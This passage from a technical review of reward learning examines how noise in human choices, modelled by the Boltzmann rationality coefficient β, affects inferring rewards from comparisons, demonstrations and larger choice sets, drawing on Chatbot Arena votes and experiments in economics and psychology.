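Xing proves a similar result for whole datasets. If each pair can have its own default, any set of rewards can explain any set of votes. Without defaults, the majority on each pair favors the option with the higher reward wherever β is above zero. The sizes of the reward gaps are still unknown, because any rewards that agree with the majorities will fit the votes once each pair has a suitable β. A designer who only wants the best of three answers may not need the sizes, but someone training a system to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely large harm does.

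Neither more votes of the same kind nor a larger neural network will remove this ambiguity. A Bayesian prior will favour one explanation over the others, but that ranking comes from the prior, not from what people chose.

Progress requires either a restriction on the model from outside the data or a different kind of measurement. For example, showing each pair in both orders reveals the part of the default that comes from position, but not the part that comes from formatting. Response times and gaze can also provide information that votes don't. *Users as Annotators* (2025) restricts the model by giving each user one level of attentiveness for all prompts, but it suggests that attention may fall when answers are long and detailed, and this kind of variation creates cycles.

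Pairwise choices can also hide correlated errors, such as a tendency to overrate two options at the same moments. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that no number of pairwise choices can recover the correlation, at least when the errors are normally distributed, and argues for asking people to pick the best of three options.

### How many more labels low attention requires

Even if the designer knows β, low attention is expensive. Suppose the system already knows that one of two options is better by δ and only has to work out which. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of independent votes, *n*, that any method needs to keep its probability of error at or below α:

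$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

For an error of 5% and a gap of 1, the lower bound is about 3 votes when β = 1 and 324 when β = 0.1. A tenfold drop in attention requires about a hundred times as many labels because the bound depends on the square of β. The ratio is similar in practice, since taking the majority vote would require 11 votes in the first case and about 1,080 in the second.

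This changes how a designer should spend a labelling budget. If raters took twenty times as long over each comparison but β rose from 0.1 to 1, learning the same amount from the careful labels would still cost about a fifth as much as from the quick ones. At β = 0 the vote is independent of the true gap, so no number of votes will reveal which option is better.

It also undermines the common rule of thumb that the most informative questions are those on which people are evenly divided. The rule holds under Bradley–Terry with a constant β, but raters who choose at random are also evenly divided, and their votes carry no information about reward. Xing extends the argument to systems that choose among many reward functions and pick each question based on earlier answers. Raters' attention limits the total information these systems can get, and cleverly chosen questions cannot overcome that limit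 unless they also change raters' attention.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The options here are the models, so each model gets one score across all prompts. Xing started with 57,477 contests, dropped the 31% that were ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

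The analysis splits the observed log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, then measures the remainder's share of the total sum of squares. Some cyclic remainder will appear by chance in any finite set of votes. To estimate how much, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry, used the fit to simulate 2,000 sets of votes of the same size, and measured the share in each. The share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was 4.2% in the real votes. Chance alone would produce a share at least that large less than 1% of the time (*p* = 0.008).

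The result depends somewhat on how ties are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the evidence weakened to *p* = 0.06. Neither treatment is ideal for testing this theory, since a rater who misses a hidden difference might well call a tie. Splitting the votes by topic is also inconclusive. The cyclic excess was largest for coding prompts, as one would expect if code is hard to evaluate, but that estimate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.088). Mathematical prompts showed no excess, even though checking mathematics also takes effort.

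The misfit is small. After correcting for sampling noise, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses 0.0013 bits per comparison, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. For a pair with nearly even votes, that is equivalent to an error of about two percentage points in the vote share. A small average loss is somewhat reassuring for predicting votes from the scores, but less so for reward inference, because differences that raters consistently miss don't produce cycles.

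Nor do the cycles have to come from attention. Xing's analysis pools many voters and prompts, and Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how pooling can produce the same pattern. In an experiment on snacks, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and only 61% favoured KitKat over Fruit Snacks. One might conclude that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare. But Si reproduces all three percentages with a population in which nobody ever hesitates:

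| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

Differences in taste cannot explain every pattern of choices. If 90% choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, then among people with fixed rankings at least 80% must choose A over C. A figure of 60% would mean that some people found that comparison difficult. The votes in Xing's ranking example (60%, 88% and 60%) are within this kind of limit, so people with fixed but differing tastes could have cast them. Si tested both explanations on data from two existing experiments, one on snacks and one on the similarity of images. In both, differences between people explained the data better than difficulty did.

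*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) followed up Xing's analysis with far more votes, 1.8 million from Chatbot Arena, and found a pattern that seems to contradict the attention theory. It tested a prediction from choice theory that votes between closely related models should be more lopsided than the models' scores imply, because people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. The votes were more lopsided, as predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, when their results against other models implied 60.3%. Relative to unrelated pairs, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts for two versions of the same model, 1.26 times for two sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company.

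Bakshi and colleagues argue that limited attention predicts the opposite, since near-copies should be hard to tell apart. Their argument holds only if similarity makes differences harder to notice. Xing's formula lets β take any value for any pair, so it can fit near-copies whose few differences are easy to notice. But this flexibility also weakens the theory, because without an independent account of which comparisons are hard, almost any departure from Bradley–Terry could be attributed to limited attention. Bakshi and colleagues also can't rule out that the pattern comes from differences between voters.

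Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a failure of scores for whole models carries over to the reward models used in training, which score individual answers to a given prompt.

### What makes a comparison hard

An experiment in economics supplies some of the missing account. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that a comparison is hard when a person has to weigh large advantages against large disadvantages. For options with several features, they measure how easy it is by the ratio

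$$\frac{\left|\sum_k b_k(x_k-y_k)\right|}{\sum_k \left|b_k(x_k-y_k)\right|}$$

Here *x*<sub>k</sub> and *y*<sub>k</sub> are the two options' values on feature *k*, and *b*<sub>k</sub> is how much that feature matters. The numerator is the overall gap in value. The denominator adds up the sizes of the differences on every feature, so they don't cancel. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature, and close to 0 when large differences nearly cancel out.

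Three phone plans from the paper show that the ratio and the gap in value can diverge. Suppose a customer uses 12 GB of data a month and currently has a plan that costs $10.95 plus $4.45 per GB.

| Alternative plan | Monthly saving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $11 plus $3.45 per GB | $11.95 | 0.99 |
| $32 plus $1.60 per GB | $13.15 | 0.24 |

The second alternative saves more money, but it is much harder to recognise as an improvement because the customer has to weigh a fee that is $21.05 higher against data charges that are $34.20 lower.

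Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio on 662 choices between phone plans, with an average of 37 responses to each. Participants chose for a customer whose data use they knew, so every question had a correct answer, and they could earn a bonus based on the money they saved. The error rate fell from about 32% at a ratio near zero to about 6% at a ratio of one. In a regression that included the ratio, the gap in value had no further effect. On the fitted line, people would miss the $11.95 saving about 6% of the time and the larger saving about 26% of the time.

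The pooling problem doesn't affect this evidence, because differences in taste cannot explain errors when everyone has the same objective. The researchers also asked participants some questions twice. Participants changed their answers about 5% of the time on the easiest comparisons and more than four times as often on the hardest.

In Xing's terms, the attention multiplier is lower when a comparison involves bigger trade-offs. Shubatt and Yang treat the difficulty of a comparison as fixed and do not model how much effort people choose to put in, as rational inattention does. Their measure could also explain the pattern among related language models. If two near-copies differ in only a few ways, voters have less to weigh up and can more easily see which is better.

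However, the measure does not cover the dangerous drug dose. Two answers that are identical except for one wrong number involve no trade-off, so their ratio is 1 and the measure classes them among the easiest comparisons, even though they are among the hardest for a rater who doesn't know the correct dose. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that some advantages are less transparent than others, but leave this out of their model. To find such hidden errors, a designer needs to know what the raters can check, which can't be determined from the options alone.

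## Estimating how noisy the choices are

A reward-inference system needs a value for β before it can interpret choices, and designers usually guess it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work mostly left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to supply β. In their main experiments, they gave the system the β used to generate the simulated demonstrations, but nobody knows that value for a real person.

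Designers can estimate β from choices instead, provided that something fixes the scale of the reward.

### Fixing the scale

As the earlier examples showed, comparisons identify only the product of β and the reward gap, however many answers the system collects. Demonstrations have the same limitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that behaviour identifies the reward divided by a noise scale τ, the inverse of β, but that choices alone do not identify τ.

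The standard training rule for language-model reward models fixes β at 1, so the raters' noise affects the scale of the scores. If the same raters became more careless, the gaps between scores would shrink. Ghosal and colleagues instead fix the scale of the reward function by requiring its weight vector to have length one. In a game with points or money, the payoffs can set the scale.

Normalising the reward assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong. A careful person with mild preferences will therefore get a low β, just like a careless person with strong ones.

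A designer who has one kind of feedback and wants only a ranking can ignore the scale of β, but the scale matters when the system combines sources. Suppose the true β is 0.5 for demonstrations and 2 for comparisons, and the designer uses 1 for both. Each demonstration then counts roughly twice as much as it should and each comparison half as much, so their relative weight is wrong by a factor of four, which rescaling the reward can't correct.

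### Calibrating on a known reward

The direct way to measure β is to ask for choices under a reward function that the designer already knows. Ghosal and colleagues show the person a calibration reward *r*′, ask for feedback that follows it, and pick the β that makes the observed choices most probable:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_i \Big[\beta\, r'(c_i) - \log \sum_{c \in C_i} \exp\big(\beta\, r'(c)\big)\Big]$$

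Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is the person's *i*-th choice, *C*<sub>i</sub> is the set it came from, and *r*′(*c*) is the reward of the trajectory that option *c* grounds to. Only β is unknown, so a one-dimensional search finds it. The designer repeats the procedure for each kind of feedback, since performing a task is often much harder than judging two recordings of it.

Take 20 comparisons in which the better option is always worth exactly one unit more, and suppose the person gets 17 right. The log-likelihood is

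$$17 \log \sigma(\beta) + 3 \log \sigma(-\beta)$$

which is highest where σ(β) equals the observed accuracy of 17/20. This gives β = ln(17/3) = 1.73. The standard error is √(1/17 + 1/3) = 0.63, and going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.0.

A person at the bottom of that interval would get 62% of such questions right, and a person at the top would get 95%. Narrowing the interval to 0.25 on either side of the estimate would take about 480 comparisons at the same accuracy.

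The choice of questions matters as well as their number. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 1, the same person would be close to guessing, and the designer would need about 50 times as many answers for the same precision. Very easy questions also give little information. If the person gets all 20 right, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows, so there is no finite estimate. The most informative gap is one at which the person answers correctly about 92% of the time. Some larger gaps are still worth including as catch trials for slips.

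### What calibration gained in tests

Ghosal and colleagues tested the procedure in simulated gridworlds of 10 by 10 tiles. Each tile had one of four colours, the reward function gave a value to each colour, and the system had to infer those values. The simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons, or "e-stops", in which they chose when to halt a robot.

For calibration, each simulated person gave 20 responses, five to each of four known reward functions. The system then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function and interpreted them using the default β of 1, the fitted β, or the true β (the "oracle"). The researchers scored the result by normalised regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward function earns as much true reward as acting on the real one, and 1 if it earns no more than acting at random.

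When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave regret much lower than the default's and close to the oracle's. Twenty responses were enough here despite the wide interval in the example above. One likely reason is that whole paths through the grid can differ by many units of reward, which makes each response more informative about a small β.

Simulated people who follow the Boltzmann model exactly are the easiest case for a method that fits that model, so Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven real people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, shown on screen as a list of colours and their values. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key. For comparisons, participants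 had unlimited time and saw how many steps each path spent on each colour.

The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the inference on the fifth, rotating through all five. For demonstrations, the fitted β gave lower regret than the default (*p* = 0.02). For comparisons, there was no significant difference (*p* = 0.34), which Ghosal and colleagues attribute to participants answering almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so if the test treated the trials as independent, the evidence for demonstrations is weaker than the *p*-value suggests.

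Calibration cannot repair every kind of error. In simulation it brought no improvement for people who overrate the chance of good outcomes.

### Why it is safer to guess low

A designer without calibration data has to guess, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low. They reason separately about mistakes and good choices.

Suppose the person picks *c*<sub>h</sub> although *c*\* was better. Under the true reward function *r*\*, the probability of this choice satisfies

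$$P(c_h \mid r^*, \hat\beta) \le \exp\big(-\hat\beta\,[r^*(c^*) - r^*(c_h)]\big)$$

because the denominator of the Boltzmann formula includes at least the term for *c*\*. The bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a mistake that costs one unit, it is 0.37 when the assumed β is 1 and 0.007 when it is 5. With a high assumed β, one mistake becomes strong evidence against the reward function the person actually has.

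When a person compares two options, the true reward function gives the correct answer a probability of at least 50% at any positive β, while every function that ranks the pair the other way gives it less than 50%. Assuming too low a β therefore never turns a correct answer into evidence for the wrong order. This result is enough for the argument, but Ghosal and colleagues claim more. They say that if the person chooses optimally, the true reward function has the highest likelihood whatever β the system assumes. That claim is too strong, because their proof leaves out the denominator, and a function that ranks the options in the same order but with bigger gaps can have a higher likelihood.

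The assumed β also controls how confident the system becomes. If it is zero, the posterior stays equal to the prior. As it rises, the posterior concentrates on reward functions under which the observed choices were the best available. In the earlier laptop example, a person who cares about the laptop and has a true β of 1 has about a 10% chance of picking the path over the laptop in exactly three of five choices. When that happens, the system gives the wrong hypothesis a probability of 62% if it assumes a β of 0.5, 73% if it assumes the true value of 1, and over 99% if it assumes 5.

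Experiments support this. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted demonstrators, raising the default β from 1 to 5 made inference worse, and lowering it to 0.5 brought it closer to the fitted result. Bajgar and colleagues tested every combination of true and assumed β in gridworlds, using four values that produced behaviour ranging from almost random to almost optimal. They compared the probability of the best action under the learned behaviour with its probability under the demonstrator's. With few demonstrations, assuming a β below the true one gave the best results. The pattern changed with the amount of data, but overall a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate.

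Guessing β too low slows learning and makes the inferred sizes of rewards less accurate. If the assumed β is half the true one, each answer in the laptop example moves the log odds half as far, so the system needs twice as many consistent answers to reach the same confidence. Ghosal and colleagues found that when the default β was too low, regret stayed close to that of the fitted method, but the inferred colour values were further from the true ones. The less accurate sizes matter only if the system needs the sizes of rewards as well as their order.

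The asymmetry also depends on a constraint on the scale of the reward, such as the unit-length restriction in these gridworlds or a prior. If a designer fits a reward model by maximum likelihood with no constraint on its scores, setting β too high or too low only rescales all the scores and doesn't change their ranking.

### When nobody can be handed a reward function

Calibration assumes that people can adopt somebody else's reward function during a test, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. Participants in their study had to look up colour values and add them, so some of their errors may have been arithmetic mistakes they would not make when following their own preferences. The estimated β would then be too low. It could also be too high, if people concentrate harder when they know there is a right answer. Ghosal and colleagues note that similar calibration has worked with a driving simulator.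 But if participants are judging which of two condolence letters is kinder, there is no known reward function to give them.

One alternative, which they mention but do not test, is to treat the reward function as unknown and average over it:

$$P(D \mid \beta) = \sum_r P(r) \prod_i P(c_i \mid r, \beta)$$

*D* is all the observed choices and *P*(*r*) is the prior. The designer picks the β that makes *D* most probable, which in effect estimates noise from how consistent each person's choices are. Suppose the designer assumes that one path is exactly one unit better than the other, but doesn't know which. If the person picks the same path 17 times out of 20, the estimate of β is again 1.73, even though nobody gave the person a goal. The scale of β now comes from the prior. If the designer had assumed a gap of two units, the same choices would have given an estimate of 0.87.

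Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, also estimate the person's utility function and the scale of the errors together, using comparisons and structural information about preferences known in advance. This avoids the artificial reward function, but the noise estimate depends on that information being correct.

A third approach is to tune β on simulated people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses separate sets of β values for demonstrations given before and after the robot directs the person's attention to neglected features. It chooses the low and high values by checking performance on simulated human feedback, so they can only be as realistic as the simulation. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several kinds of feedback at once, likewise uses separate rationality settings for simulated comparisons and demonstrations,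 with a β of 5 for comparisons.

### People who differ in reliability

Using a single β for each feedback type still assumes that an expert and a bored novice are equally reliable. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on both the teacher and the question, so that each teacher is reliable near the centre of their expertise and close to random far from it. They simulated four such teachers and used the teachers' comparisons to train two simulated machines, a cart balancing a pole and a walking figure. They compared sending each question to a random teacher with sending it to the teacher with the highest β for that question.

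| Task | Random teacher | Teacher with highest β |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 396 ± 338 | 756 ± 334 |
| Walking | 259 ± 186 | 890 ± 95 |

The figures are mean final rewards and standard deviations over five runs. The gain in walking is clear, but the results for the pole vary too much for five runs to show whether there was a gain. The system was also given each teacher's true β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be possible with real people.

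A less reliable teacher is sometimes more useful. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a perfect teacher who always prefers A to B reveals their order but not the size of the gap in value between them. A teacher who sometimes confuses options of similar value reveals more, because the frequency of the mistakes depends on the gap. The arithmetic is the same as for calibration. Once the order is known, the most informative teacher for a given gap picks the better option about 92% of the time. For a gap of 4, that teacher has a β of 0.6.

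Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers, with β spaced evenly from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. At each step, their system picked the teacher whose answer had the largest expected reduction in error. This worked better than always asking the most rational teacher, asking one at random, or always asking the teacher with a β of 1. The system started with high-β teachers to learn which features were good or bad, then moved to lower-β teachers to learn how much each feature mattered. The advantage of noisy teachers depends on knowing how noisy they are, and here too the researchers supplied every β. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) extends the problem to teachers who also differ in how much they cost to ask.

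If several people share a reward function, their answers show how reliable they are relative to one another. Suppose one person prefers A to B 88% of the time and another 73% of the time. Their log odds are about 2 and 1, so the first person's β is about twice the second's, whatever the difference in reward between A and B. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) uses this to estimate the ratios between people's β values together with the rewards, without calibration data. The ratios are enough to weight one person's answers against another's, though the overall scale is still arbitrary.

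*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to thousands of crowdworkers. Its algorithm alternates between estimating each worker's β from the current rewards and estimating the rewards from the current β values. After each round it rescales the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread, and adjusts the β values to match.

On ordinary data the benefit was small. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements about which of two faces was older. Plain Bradley–Terry put 79.0% of pairs in the right order, and the new method 79.2%. The dataset already excluded workers who failed on obvious pairs, which left less for the method to correct. On a smaller dataset about how difficult passages are to read, the new method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 69.6%, but an older method that also models reliability reached 70.0%.

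The difference was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data. Some answered at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As spammers rose to 44% of all workers, plain Bradley–Terry got much worse, while the methods that estimate a β for each worker held up best. A designer who has already screened the workers can expect little benefit from estimating individual β values. Estimating them also requires enough answers per worker. The passage data have about 19, close to the 20 in the worked example, where the interval for β ran from 0.5 to 3.0.

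### Why disagreement is not the same as noise

In language-model data, the most readily available sign of noise is disagreement between annotators. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses several measures of it, including Gini impurity and pairwise disagreement. Gini impurity is the probability that two annotators drawn at random with replacement give different labels, and pairwise disagreement is the fraction of pairs of different annotators who do. If three out of five annotators prefer answer A and two prefer answer B, the Gini impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, while pairwise disagreement is 0.6 because six of the ten possible pairs disagree. With panels this small, figures from two datasets are comparable only if both use the same measure.

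Neither measure estimates β. If every annotator independently prefers A with probability *p*, the expected pairwise disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so it contains no more information about β than the vote share does.

Annotators may also want different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, and treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as signal. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives an example from a preference dataset in which two annotators prefer different answers to the question of whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer says no, and the other calls it an open question. The annotators might still disagree if they read the answers more carefully.

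Models with one β per person handle such cases badly because they assume that everyone shares one reward function. Shejole and colleagues' model allows β to run from −1 to 1 and calls a worker with a negative value adversarial. But someone who sincerely and consistently prefers what the majority rejects gives the same answers as a saboteur, and so gets the same negative β. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which fits a reliability score for each annotator of emotional content, rightly notes that the score is an estimate within the model, not an independent measure of accuracy.

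Asking the same person twice better separates noise from differences in taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where they had first called one answer slightly better. Ignoring ties, people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would make the same choice twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Differences in taste between people cannot explain this inconsistency, although some people may have changed their minds. Repeated answers still measure only the product of β and the reward gap.

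How annotators read may also indicate how noisy their choices are. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded annotators' reading and suggests that the traces could help to distinguish differences of opinion from low confidence and poor work. However, annotators who read less of an answer were not more likely to disagree with others.

If the differences are real, each person can have their own reward function instead of their own β. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of shared reward components and gives each annotator their own weights on them. Once the components are learned, a few comparisons are enough to estimate a new annotator's weights. With so few answers, though, a misclick can be mistaken for an unusual preference, so repeating some of the questions is worthwhile here too.

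## How noise changes with the number and similarity of options

In experiments where the researchers knew the right answer, the noise in people's choices depended on the set of options. A β measured on choices between two options may therefore be wrong when the same person picks the best of ten chatbot answers or shows a robot one path out of millions. A designer who reuses that β assumes that the noise is the same in each case.

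### Error models that diverge in large sets

Take a set of *n* options in which one is better by one unit and all the others are equal. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the best option a probability of

$$P(\text{best}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+n-1}$$

Every worse option adds 1 to the denominator, so the probability of choosing the best option falls as the set grows. Two other simple models of error behave quite differently. In one, the person picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise picks the best option. In the other, the person examines ten random options, or all of them if there are fewer than ten, and picks the best.

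| Options | Finds the best: Boltzmann, β = 3 | Finds the best: 10% slips | Finds the best: examines ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 69% | 91% | 100% |
| 100 | 17% | 90% | 10% |

The Boltzmann model and the slip model predict the same choices when there are only two options. With 100 options, the Boltzmann model predicts that the person will usually choose wrong, while the slip model still predicts an error at most 10% of the time.

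Turning the formula round gives the β that a designer would infer from an accuracy of *p*:

$$\beta = \ln\frac{(n-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

For the person who slips, this β is 2.9 with two options, 4.5 with ten and 6.8 with 100, although the person has not changed. The person who examines ten options has no finite β with two or ten options, and a β of 2.4 with 100.

A β estimated from pairs can therefore mislead inference from larger sets. Suppose the system has no prior information about which of 100 options is best and sees one choice. By symmetry, its posterior probability that the chosen option is the best equals the accuracy it assumes for the person. If it uses the β of 2.9 estimated from the slip-prone person's pairs, it gives the chosen option a 16% chance of being the best, when the true figure is 90%. The person who examines ten options answers pairs flawlessly, which suggests an enormous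 β, so the system becomes almost certain that the chosen option is the best, when the true figure is 10%.

### What the satisficing derivation leaves open

The derivation by Jeon and colleagues might seem to determine which quantity should stay the same. They start from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They model a satisficing person as someone whose expected reward falls short of the best available by an amount ε. Many probability distributions have that expected reward, and Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the most entropy, which is the most spread-out one, because any other would build in assumptions about the person that the shortfall alone does not justify.

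Write $p_c$ for the probability of option *c* and $r_c$ for its reward. The problem is to maximise

$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c p_c = 1, \qquad \sum_c p_c\, r_c = r_{\max} - \varepsilon$$

Attach a multiplier λ to the first constraint and β to the second, then set the derivative with respect to each $p_c$ to zero:

$$-\ln p_c - 1 + \lambda + \beta r_c = 0$$

It follows that $p_c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta r_c)$, which is the Boltzmann formula. The rationality coefficient β is the multiplier on the shortfall constraint, so it takes the value that makes the average shortfall equal ε. Expected reward rises with β, so each ε corresponds to exactly one β, which is negative for a person who does worse than choosing at random.

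But this correspondence holds only within one set of options. In the example above, every wrong choice costs one unit, so the expected shortfall equals the error rate. Keeping it at 0.05 requires a β of 2.9 with two options, 5.1 with ten and 7.5 with 100. With two options, an expected shortfall of 0.5 means choosing at random (β = 0), but with 100 options it requires a β of 4.6. As options are added, a person's ε could stay fixed while β rises, or β could stay fixed while ε rises, and the derivation is equally consistent with both.

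Jeon and colleagues show that satisficing is equivalent to Boltzmann rationality when satisficing is defined by its average result. In Simon's version, a person looks at options one by one and takes the first that clears a threshold. Someone who does this without error never picks an option below the threshold if there is one above it, and the order of search determines which of the options above it they pick. A Boltzmann chooser with the same average reward would sometimes pick a very bad option and would favour the best of the good ones.

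### Choosing among sums

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) studied how people choose between dollar amounts written out in words as sums. Each amount took three or seven additions and subtractions to work out. Twenty-two students made 657 choices from sets of 10, 20 or 40 amounts, with no time limit, and were paid the amounts they had chosen in two randomly selected rounds.

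| Options | Missed the best (3 operations) | Average loss | Fitted β | Missed the best (7 operations) | Average loss | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | $0.41 | 0.68 | 24% | $1.69 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 22% | $1.10 | 0.52 | 56% | $4.00 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 29% | $2.30 | 0.36 | 65% | $7.12 | 0.20 |

The β values, which are per dollar, come from a model in which people see each amount with a Gumbel-distributed error. Caplin and colleagues report the standard deviation of that error, and β is 1.28 divided by it. Going from 10 to 40 options cuts β almost in half at both levels of difficulty. The average loss rises more than fourfold, so ε was not constant for these students either.

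With a fixed β, performance should have declined only slightly. The amounts came from an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4, so most were small and a few were large. With this distribution, the average gap between the best and second-best option stays at about $4 however large the set is, and most of the extra options in a large set are far below the best. At the β fitted to ten simple sums, going to 40 options should raise the failure rate by at most about four percentage points, but it rose by 22.

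A second version of the experiment, with 76 students, helps to explain why. The computer paid out whichever amount was selected at a random moment, so students had a reason to keep the best amount they had found selected, and each switch revealed a step in their search. With simple sums, 94% to 97% of their selections were consistent with moving only to more valuable options, compared with 82% to 86% with complex sums. Larger sets had almost no effect on these figures. The students compared amounts about as well in a set of 40 as in a set of ten, but they stopped before examining every option. The Boltzmann model puts all 40 amounts in its denominator, so it has to treat the resulting choice set error as noise.

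Caplin and colleagues also tested the idea that students examined every option but miscalculated. They simulated choices from the fitted error model, which predicted too few failures. This test is less convincing than the evidence from switching because the simulation may not have matched the fitted model. When a model of this kind is fitted by maximum likelihood, its average predicted loss should equal the average observed loss, but the simulated losses were between 30% and 50% of the real ones.

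Most students stopped once they found an amount above some threshold, as Simon proposed. In theory, the best threshold depends on how much effort it takes to examine another option, not on how many options there are. But in the untimed experiment, the estimated threshold for simple sums rose from about $10 in sets of ten to $12 in sets of 20 and $16 in sets of 40. Given the distribution of amounts, the expected number of options above the threshold stayed at about one per set for simple sums, but rose from about one to three for complex sums. Aiming for the top option or so, whatever the size of the set, could therefore explain the thresholds for simple sums but not those for complex sums.

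### Poor search and poor choice

β can also fall for reasons other than unexamined options. Duffy, Gussman and Smith (2019), in *Judgments of length in the economics laboratory*, asked 92 people to pick the longest of two to six lines. Participants clicked on a line's letter to display it and could see only one line at a time, so the researchers knew which lines each person had viewed. Pay increased with the length of the chosen line, and each trial lasted 15 seconds.

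| Lines | Chose the longest | Fitted β (per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 0.131 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.128 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.115 |
| 5 | 64% | 0.110 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.094 |

Accuracy would fall somewhat even at a constant β, since each extra line is another chance to go wrong. The fitted β fell as well, by 28%. Incomplete search explains very little of this, because in 97.4% of the wrong choices the person had viewed the longest line. (The paper gives 98.9%, but its own counts imply the lower figure.)

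Time and memory are the more likely causes. People looked at each line for more than six seconds when there were two lines, but for only about two seconds when there were six. They also seem to have forgotten what they saw early on. In trials with six lines, they chose the longest line 79% of the time when it was last in alphabetical order and 51% of the time when it was first.

Duffy and colleagues tested the role of memory by having people hold either a one-digit or a six-digit number in mind during each trial. After adjusting for trial difficulty and the number of lines, they found that the six-digit number lowered the odds of choosing the longest line by about 15%. People holding the six-digit number also searched less, but counting only the lines they had viewed barely changed the estimate, so the load made the choice itself noisier. The effect is small, though, and raw accuracy differed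 by less than one percentage point.

The experiment also provides some support for the Boltzmann model. For every number of lines, it fitted the choices better than a model with normally distributed errors of equal spread. Its functional form fitted the choices reasonably well as long as the researchers estimated a new β for each number of lines.

People search and choose less well when they have very little time. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, gave 41 hungry students three seconds to choose a snack and tracked their eye movements. The students had rated all the snacks beforehand.

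| Snacks on screen | Snacks looked at | Chose the best of those they had looked at |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 76% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 73% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 69% |

When the number of snacks rose from four to 16, the number that people looked at less than doubled. As a result, the chance that they saw the best snack during their initial search fell from 68% to 43%. Their ability to choose among the snacks they had seen declined much less. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the ratings, since a student who rated two snacks equally may still have preferred one.

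### Does anything stay constant?

None of the quantities that would make extrapolation easy stayed constant across set sizes in these experiments. Accuracy fell as set size grew in all of them. Losses rose in the sums experiment, which rules out a fixed ε, and β fell for both sums and lines. Measures of the choice process changed least. Students working on sums switched to better amounts about equally reliably at every set size, and students choosing snacks looked at only a few more when more were displayed.

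A designer who has to extrapolate from pairs to larger sets should therefore expect β to fall, although it would have to rise under the slip model or the satisficing derivation with a fixed ε. A lower β is also the safer guess, for the reasons Ghosal and colleagues gave. It is harder to say how far to lower it, because the drop of 28% between two and six lines and the drop of almost half between 10 and 40 sums come from different tasks with different time limits.

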